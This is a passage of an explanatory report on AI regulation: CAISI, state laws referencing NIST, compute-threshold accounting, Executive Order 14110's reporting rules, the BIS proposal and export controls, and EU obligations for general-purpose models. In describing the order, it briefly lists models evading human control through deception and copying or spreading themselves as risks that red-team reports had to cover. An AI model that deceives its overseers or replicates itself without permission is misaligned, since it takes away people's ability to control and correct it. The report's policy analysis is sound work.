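CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, Reuters relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cyber directors (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

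Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring the unit more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published reports, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the critics were right.

CAISI's budget is small. Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work in the 2026 fiscal year, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Ten million dollars is about an eighth of what the British institute receives. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget higher, at $15 million, but estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan.

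No statute yet establishes CAISI, though a House committee advanced a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI also has a role in the voluntary testing framework that followed an executive order the same month. The White House finalised that framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI cannot compel a developer to provide a model under either its agreements or a voluntary framework.

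### State laws that reward following NIST

States can attach legal benefits to NIST's documents without asking NIST or Congress, and they did so first for data security. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against some lawsuits after a data breach if its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. When NIST revises the framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version. The company has to prove the defence in court, whereas the EU's presumption of conformity already applies when a provider puts a product on the market.

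Texas applied the idea to AI in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act prohibits a short list of practices, such as building an AI system that intentionally encourages self-harm. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue.

The Texas act gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. A company that follows the profile but learns of the violation from the attorney general does not clearly qualify. The EU's presumption of conformity doesn't depend on who finds the violation, and it covers far more duties.

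The Texas act refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST, or an administration directing it, can change the terms of a Texas defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. The 2024 edition lists twelve risks of generative AI, including threats to information integrity and environmental impacts, which overlap with subjects the White House wants removed from the main framework. If NIST also deleted these risks from the profile, a company could ignore them and still qualify for the defence.

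Colorado planned to go further with its 2024 AI act, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in decisions on hiring, loans, housing and so on. An organisation using such a system would have needed a risk management programme, with NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as reference points. One that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if it otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The act also presumed that an organisation had taken reasonable care if it met the act's detailed duties. This presumption was closer to the EU's than the Texas defence is, although following NIST's framework alone would not have been enough to qualify for it.

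Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before June with a narrower law due to apply from January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices and explanations for people affected by automated decisions. It drops the risk management programme and the defence tied to NIST's framework. Companies that adopted the framework to prepare for the 2024 act may still find it useful, but it will not give them that defence.

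### Procurement, contracts and courts

The federal government can also make a NIST document compulsory by refusing to buy from companies that don't follow it. For cybersecurity, the Defense Department's contracts require companies that hold certain sensitive information to meet NIST Special Publication 800-171, which is otherwise only guidance. Its second revision contains 110 security requirements.

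MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its compliance with the publication. An outside consultant then put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Contractors must follow the publication, so the arrangement is stricter for them than the EU's presumption of conformity.

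Federal buying rules for AI are looser. OMB's memoranda of April 2025 require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, and get what they need from vendors to do both. They do not make compliance with NIST's AI framework a general condition of sale. A future administration could add that condition without new legislation, but it would first have to define compliance, because the framework has no pass mark.

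Private buyers face the same problem. A hospital can require a supplier of diagnostic software to follow NIST's framework and sue for breach of contract if the supplier doesn't. The hospital would probably do better to ask for specifics, such as error rates for each group of patients, or for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which outside auditors can check. Such a clause binds only the parties to the contract and, unlike the EU's presumption of conformity, doesn't protect the supplier from a regulator.

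Courts can give a voluntary document weight even when no legislature or contract mentions it. In a negligence case, the question is usually whether the defendant took reasonable care, and American courts often admit industry standards as evidence of what that means. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

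Following common practice does not guarantee that a defendant will win. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Most tug operators did not supply radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By the same logic, a jury could find that an AI developer followed NIST's framework and was still careless, or that it ignored the framework and took enough care by other means. A European authority must start by presuming that a product meeting a cited standard is lawful, while an American jury can decide from the evidence how much weight to give NIST's framework.

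## How is training compute counted, and why did lawmakers choose it?

Developers estimate a model's training compute from either the model's design or the hardware that trained it. Either calculation is simple multiplication, but deciding which computation to include is harder. Training an advanced model involves a lot of computation besides the main run, so a model near a threshold can fall above or below it depending on what the developer counts.

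### Estimating from the model's design

For a dense language model, which uses all of its parameters to process every piece of text, the standard estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens, which are words and word fragments. A token counts each time the model processes it. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

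The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations.

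Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same total in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That total is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the usual US threshold of 10^26. The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, but this adds little for large models and texts of ordinary length.

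### Estimating from the hardware

The other estimate works for any kind of model:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips and H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. U is the share of that peak that the chips achieve on average, and L is the length of the run in seconds. Take a run on 16,000 chips with a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second each, at 40% of peak, for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

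16,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP

These figures are close to Meta's. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which have this peak speed, and achieved 38% to 43% of it. Chips fall short of their peak partly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At the example's pace, the cluster would pass the EU threshold after about 18 days, finish training the 405-billion-parameter model after about 69, and pass the US threshold after about 183 if it kept running.

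The share of peak is usually the least certain of the four numbers. For an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumed 50%. At 40%, the compute estimate would be a fifth lower.

### Number formats and sparse models

Computers can store numbers in longer or shorter formats, and chips process the shorter ones faster. An H100's peak speed roughly doubles when the chip switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. A developer that switches to 8-bit numbers may finish sooner, but its total under the first formula stays the same. Under the hardware formula, the developer has to use the 8-bit peak speed, or it will miss about half of the operations.

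The EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, while the 2023 US executive order also counted integer operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) advised the EU to refer to operations in general, in case training methods change.

Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so developers count only those. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the threshold. The lower figure is correct because unused parameters add no operations. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they offer that formula only for dense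 models. For other models, a developer can multiply the number of passes by the operations per pass.

### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute. According to a recital, this includes compute used for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. In an annex to its guidelines, the Commission derives a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

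| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the provider merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
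| Research and failed experiments that contribute only lessons for people | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. Generating it takes only forward passes, so it requires about two operations per parameter per token, instead of the six required for training. But if a 405-billion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth, generating them would take 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about four-fifths of the EU threshold. The Commission counts the discarded tokens too, because the developer had to generate them to find the ones it kept.

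It leaves out public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own synthetic data before training on it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) anticipate this in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would exempt open resources in general, but suggest that regulators could still count those that the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example within six months.

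Reinforcement learning after the main training run also adds a large amount of compute. The model attempts many tasks, and training adjusts it to favour the attempts that scored well. The Commission's examples do not mention the technique by name, but the compute used for its parameter updates clearly counts. Generating the attempts probably counts too, since they are unpublished output that the developer uses for training. Training a separate reward model to score the attempts does not count.

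Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute. They noted that the research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, and that re-measuring the total for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. They also reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and that the largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. This last argument is weaker now because leading developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so leaving it out could omit a substantial part of the total.

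*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. So a published estimate may be lower than the total a provider must calculate for the EU.

Roughly speaking, the Commission counts failed work only if some of it ended up in the model. An abandoned experiment doesn't count, even if it taught the researchers a better method. By the same logic, a provider could probably leave out work lost in a crash. Such losses are routine in large runs. Meta lists 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone. A provider using the hardware formula would have to subtract the lost work, because the formula includes the time its chips spent on it.

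Casper and colleagues would count more, including abandoned branches of a training run, because developers could otherwise keep large parts of a project out of the total. But research often serves several models at once, and they acknowledge that it isn't always clear which model's total should include it. They would exempt computation that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that thresholds don't discourage it. The Commission counts such training because it updates the model's parameters.

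### The distillation loophole

Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a parent model, usually a larger one. The compute used to train the parent does not count, and this is the most consequential exclusion. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including one trillion generated by the 405-billion-parameter parent. Training takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the synthetic tokens takes 8.1 × 10^23. The total is about 1.5 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold, even though training the parent took 3.8 × 10^25.

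Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole". By their account, the Commission's draft guidelines counted the compute used to train the parent model, but the final version excludes it. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. The company partly distilled V3 from DeepSeek-R1, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train R1.

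The exclusion is defensible, because counting the parent's training would put every small model distilled from a leading one over the threshold, including models too weak to pose any large-scale risk. But it works best when the parent is itself subject to the rules, and a parent that the developer never releases may not be.

### Room for error

Providers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%. The Commission expects them to document their assumptions. A provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was 1.15 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Estimates that close to the threshold will probably be rare, because developers plan large runs carefully and totals vary by factors of ten or more.

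The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts differently should be prepared to justify its method.

### The case for using compute

When the Commission set a separate, lower criterion of 10^23 FLOP for deciding which models are general-purpose, it explained that it preferred compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission called compute an imperfect proxy, but the most suitable approach at present.

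Heim and Koessler make a fuller case, as does *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which comes mainly from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they shared no author.

One advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, because the developer has to reserve chips and plan the run in advance. A recital in the AI Act makes the same point. An early estimate lets the developer secure its systems before there is a valuable model to steal. By contrast, tests of what a model can do require at least a partly trained model, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release.

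Compute is also easy to measure because the developer already has the numbers, whereas a good evaluation of dangerous capabilities takes expert work and can soon be out of date. A threshold based on a benchmark score would be easier to evade. A developer might lower its model's score on one test without making the model much less capable, but using less compute with a given training method generally does make it less capable. Distillation weakens this argument because a developer can benefit from a parent model's compute without having to count it.

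The most important claim is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its prediction error. Meta relied on them to plan its 405-billion-parameter model. It trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and measured how much probability they gave to the correct answers on a science benchmark. It then used results from older models to convert probability into accuracy, and its forecast for a model with thousands of times more compute was only slightly too low.

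This is good evidence that compute predicts performance when one developer scales up one training recipe. A legal threshold applies to developers with different data and methods, and across them compute predicts performance less reliably. Prediction error is also only a rough guide to useful abilities, which are themselves only a rough guide to danger. Heim and Koessler accept this and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

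A high threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that a run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments. They assumed an H100 rented for $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic. At that price and 40% of peak speed, the larger run would cost about $126 million. Either figure is beyond most start-ups and university departments. But the protection shrinks over time, because the computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. California's legislature tried to address this in a 2024 bill that would have covered a newly trained model only if its compute also cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

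Finally, outsiders can in principle check a developer's figure. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies use these records to estimate whether a customer has passed a reporting threshold, without seeing the model or its training data. A customer's total use sets an upper limit on the compute used in any single training run.

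That limit can be far too high. For the 90-day run above, a cloud company that knew only the number of chips, their peak speed and the time would calculate a maximum of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the US threshold, although the run used less than half of that. For a closer estimate, the company would need to know what share of their peak speed the chips reached, and whether the customer was training one model, training several or serving users. If a developer trains on its own hardware, as Meta did, there is no cloud company to ask.

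### A first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds want them to serve as a first filter that triggers notification duties, evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards a model needed. They do not claim that a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and none of the arguments above shows that it does. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions, such as stronger security, to start at the threshold, as long as the developer could drop them if the model turned out to be safe enough.

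They compare this with how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose. Counting users is an easy way to decide which platforms to examine, though a platform with many users is not necessarily harmful.

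Heim and Koessler argue that when compute alone serves as a filter, it should trigger cheaper and less final requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold or a more precise measure. They would not tie most AI rules to compute. Discrimination by hiring software, for example, depends on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

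## What was the first US federal reporting rule, and why did it end?

The first federal reporting duty for advanced AI models came from section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then, the Commerce Department had carried out one mandatory survey and proposed a permanent rule, but had not finished the rule.

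### The three triggers

The order addressed "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that work across a wide range of contexts and perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

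A developer can't tell before training whether a model will fit that description. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, three interim triggers applied:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
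- any computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, and with its machines linked at over 100 gigabits per second

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a training run of 10^23 operations would cost around $70,000. A university laboratory could afford that, so this trigger gave small developers much less protection from reporting than the other two did.

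### How many chips make a reportable cluster?

To convert the cluster threshold into chips, divide it by the peak speed of one chip. For Nvidia's H100, working with 16-bit numbers:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

The answer depends heavily on the number format, which the order did not specify. It also depends on whether the owner counts sparsity, a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and can double the advertised speed.

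| Basis for the H100's peak speed | Operations per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.99 × 10^15 | About 101,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1.98 × 10^15 | About 51,000 |
| 8-bit numbers with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | About 25,000 |

The owner of 60,000 H100s would have been well below the threshold on the first reading and above it on the second. The order referred to a theoretical maximum for training AI, and developers can train with 8-bit numbers, so the second reading seems better and a cautious owner would have reported.

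On any of these readings, the cluster threshold was high compared with the one for models. A cluster that just met it, running at 40% of its peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster a third of the size could do the same in about three months without being reportable. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 came to about a sixth of the threshold in 16-bit terms. The cluster threshold therefore did little to identify developers who were about to pass 10^26 operations, and they had to report anyway. It mainly extended reporting to companies that owned very large clusters but rented them to others.

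The networking condition excluded chips linked too slowly to train one model together efficiently. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning two machines counted as linked if a chain of fast connections joined them, even without a direct cable.

### What companies had to report

The order required three kinds of information from companies that were developing a covered model or showed an intention to develop one.

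| Subject | What the company had to report |
|---|---|
| Training | Current and planned work on covered models, and the physical and cyber protections for the training process |
| Model weights | Who owned and possessed them, and how the company protected them |
| Red-team tests | Results, and any steps taken to improve them or to strengthen security |

Cluster owners had to report that a cluster existed, where it was, and how much computing power it had.

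The order required companies to report the results of red-team tests based on guidelines that NIST would write, though the guidelines themselves were voluntary. Until NIST wrote them, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, or a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

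Section 4.2 required developers only to disclose information. It did not require them to pass a test, fix a weakness or wait for approval before training. A developer that had not tested its model for biological weapons risks could apparently comply by saying so, and the most careful companies would have had the most problems to report.

A separate part of section 4.2 directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The interim test applied both general thresholds, so it covered only models that required more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster that met the hardware threshold. This part relied on the president's emergency economic powers rather than the law used to require domestic reports.

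### The Defense Production Act argument

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require these reports. The act, a Korean War law, lets the president prepare industry to supply the national defence. It also allows the president to obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as needed to administer the act. This includes studying whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier order had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs export controls.

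BIS had long used the power to survey industries about matters such as their finances, supply chains and research. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models. A one-off survey of a strategically important industry is close to what the act describes. It was less clear whether BIS could use the same power to impose an indefinite reporting duty and to ask about the safety of commercial products.

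When BIS proposed its rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. BIS said the government therefore had to know who could build such models and what dangerous capabilities the models had, so that it could prepare for adversaries who used those capabilities. The government also had to know how reliable the models were, because an unpredictable model in a weapon could kill people, and how secure they were, because an enemy might disable or manipulate them.

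The act's wording helps BIS because it covers reports and record-keeping as well as studies, leaves much to the president's discretion, and includes homeland security in its definition of national defence. The passages BIS quoted do not limit the government to asking once. An industry whose products change every few months is also hard to assess from a year-old survey.

The opposing argument is that the power exists to help the government administer the Defense Production Act, which is about industrial supply. Asking how many companies can train a large model fits that purpose well, but asking whether a public chatbot could help a terrorist looks more like general safety regulation, especially under an order with "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" in its title. If any link between a product and defence is enough, a president could demand quarterly reports from most of the economy. Courts might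 hesitate to find such a broad power in a provision about gathering information. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024 had also ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

BIS probably had the better argument on the survey and on questions about training plans, hardware and security. Its case for a permanent duty to report on misuse was weaker, though still plausible. The order ended before a court could decide. Even a clear win would only have let BIS collect information. It would have needed some other authority to make a developer change a dangerous model.

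### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS released its proposal on 9 September 2024 and accepted comments until 11 October. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes the reports as a way to assess "defense-relevant capabilities", in keeping with the proposal's legal basis.

The proposal covered American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations set up under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres could count as companies. The proposal did not cover foreign developers with no American presence.

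BIS also adjusted the triggers.

| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same, but for a "training run" |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
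| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

Excluding sparsity removed the lowest of the three chip counts for the H100. But BIS still did not name a number format, so the threshold could mean either 51,000 or 101,000 chips, depending on the format. Dropping the single-building condition made it harder to avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over neighbouring sites, while the higher network-speed threshold exempted some clusters with slower networks. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the standard formula for training compute.

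The proposal was less clear about which computation to count. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. That would leave out the generation of synthetic data, which the European Commission counts if the data is not public. BIS also didn't explain whether to add together several runs on the same model, each below 10^26 operations.

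Reporting would have worked in two stages. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a covered activity or planned one in the next six months. BIS would then send questions on the order's three subjects and on other safety, reliability or national security matters. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

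Suppose the rule had been in force and a developer had decided in March 2025 to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August. The developer would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, because that notice covered plans up to 15 October. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May, about two months before training began. After its last covered activity, the developer would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

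BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It noted that the model threshold was higher than the compute used for "all or virtually all models in use", so companies would at first mostly have reported plans. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 83 hours per company each quarter, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time, which is a small cost for a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

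In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but the order let Commerce change the threshold, and reporting is a fairly mild requirement for a harmless model that exceeds it.

Secrecy was a more practical difficulty. BIS acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The proposal would have given one agency descriptions of how every leading American developer protects its model weights, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The Defense Production Act bars publication of such answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence. This protects companies, but the public would have learned little about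 what the reports contained or whether BIS did anything with them.

### What happened to the proposal after the revocation

Trump revoked Order 14110 on the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revoking order was entitled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The comment period on the BIS proposal had closed 101 days before the revocation, and BIS had not issued a final rule.

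BIS's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 still listed the proposal at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This is weak evidence that anyone intended to finish it, because agencies often leave old entries on these lists. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarises a later agenda and does not list the proposal among its pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. But the summary covers only rules affecting international trade, so the omission does not show that BIS formally withdrew the proposal. In practice the proposal is no longer active, and its quarterly reporting duty never took effect.

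The January 2024 survey is the only reporting on covered models that the order is known to have produced. The companies' answers to BIS are confidential, so it is hard to judge how useful they were.

The Defense Production Act remained in force after the order was revoked. The proposed rule had cited the act and the older delegation to Commerce as well as Order 14110, so another administration could start a new survey without waiting for Congress. It would also face the unresolved dispute over the scope of the act.

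### The export rule on model weights

In its last week, the Biden administration used the threshold of 10^26 operations for a second purpose. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, tightened export controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some AI models. It took effect on 13 January 2025 as an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into effect before considering public comments. Most compliance was due to start on 15 May.

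The new control applied to closed-weight models (those whose weights are not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting their weights would have required a licence, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. Passing the threshold would have had a much heavier consequence than under the reporting proposal. A developer could have trained the model freely at home but might have needed a licence to copy its weights to a data centre abroad.

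Exceptions made the rule narrower than its 10^26 threshold alone would have. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export weights without a licence to destinations that were not under an arms embargo. Even above the threshold, the rule left out open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since there is little point in guarding a model's weights when anyone can download a better model. Each stronger open model would have automatically exempted more closed models, whereas the reporting proposal depended on officials to update its threshold.

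The export rule had a firmer legal basis than the reporting proposal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 expressly authorises Commerce to require licences for controlled items, whereas the reporting proposal relied on a broad reading of a power to conduct surveys. Commerce nevertheless announced in a press release on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would rescind the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it.

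GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the process for rescinding it. It also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, although Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

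BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For the eighteen months before that, the rule was still binding, but the government had promised not to apply it. The law firm says it was unclear during that period which parts of the rule were still valid.

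### How durable is a duty based on an executive order?

An executive order is a quick way to start. BIS sent companies a survey within three months, while the EU's standards bodies took more than three years to get their first AI standard cited. An order can also let officials set and revise a threshold. Speed is valuable because nobody yet knows which information regulators will need.

But the next president can end the duty just as quickly, and companies know this. A developer that expected a change of government in early 2025 had little reason to build a permanent reporting team in late 2024, even if it was willing to answer one survey.

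Finishing the proposed rule before January 2025 might not have kept the reports coming. BIS would normally have needed a new rulemaking to repeal the rule, but the fate of the export rule suggests that officials could have stopped collecting the reports without one. The binding text would have made it easier for a later administration to resume collection, if the rule had survived that long. A federal statute is harder to repeal, but it also depends on an administration willing to enforce it.

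Commerce kept its underlying export powers after abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, and it appears to have used them against two released Anthropic models in June 2026, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. The 10^26 figure also remains in state laws, which a president cannot revoke by executive order.

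## What must a developer do in the EU once a model passes a threshold?

The EU uses two compute figures for general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP usually counts as general-purpose, and its provider must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The higher figure is in the Act itself, while the lower one comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which do not bind providers.

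Take a hypothetical start-up in Lisbon that trains three language models, each larger than the last.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Not general-purpose |
| Medium | 7 billion | 10 trillion | 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose |
| Large | 200 billion | 12 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk |

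### General-purpose models

The act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, which is hard for a company to check. The European Commission's guidelines therefore add an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech passes this test but is too narrow to be general-purpose. An unusually versatile model can qualify even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP.

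In its spring 2025 consultation, the Commission proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It wanted a figure typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a lot of data, because a recital in the act describes such models as general-purpose. The Commission later raised the figure to 10^23. Several of its reference examples fell below that, but academic groups and non-profits had trained those models purely for research, and the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the act was meant to cover. For a billion-parameter model, 10^22 FLOP corresponds to about 1.7 trillion training tokens and 10^23 to about 17 trillion. The start-up's small model would have met the first figure but is well below the second. By July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that met even the higher figure, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a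 general purpose AI model or not*.

For the medium model, the start-up has four duties under Article 53:

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out
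- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

If the start-up were based outside the EU, it would also need an authorised representative there. None of these duties requires the model to pass a test, and the start-up does not need approval to release it.

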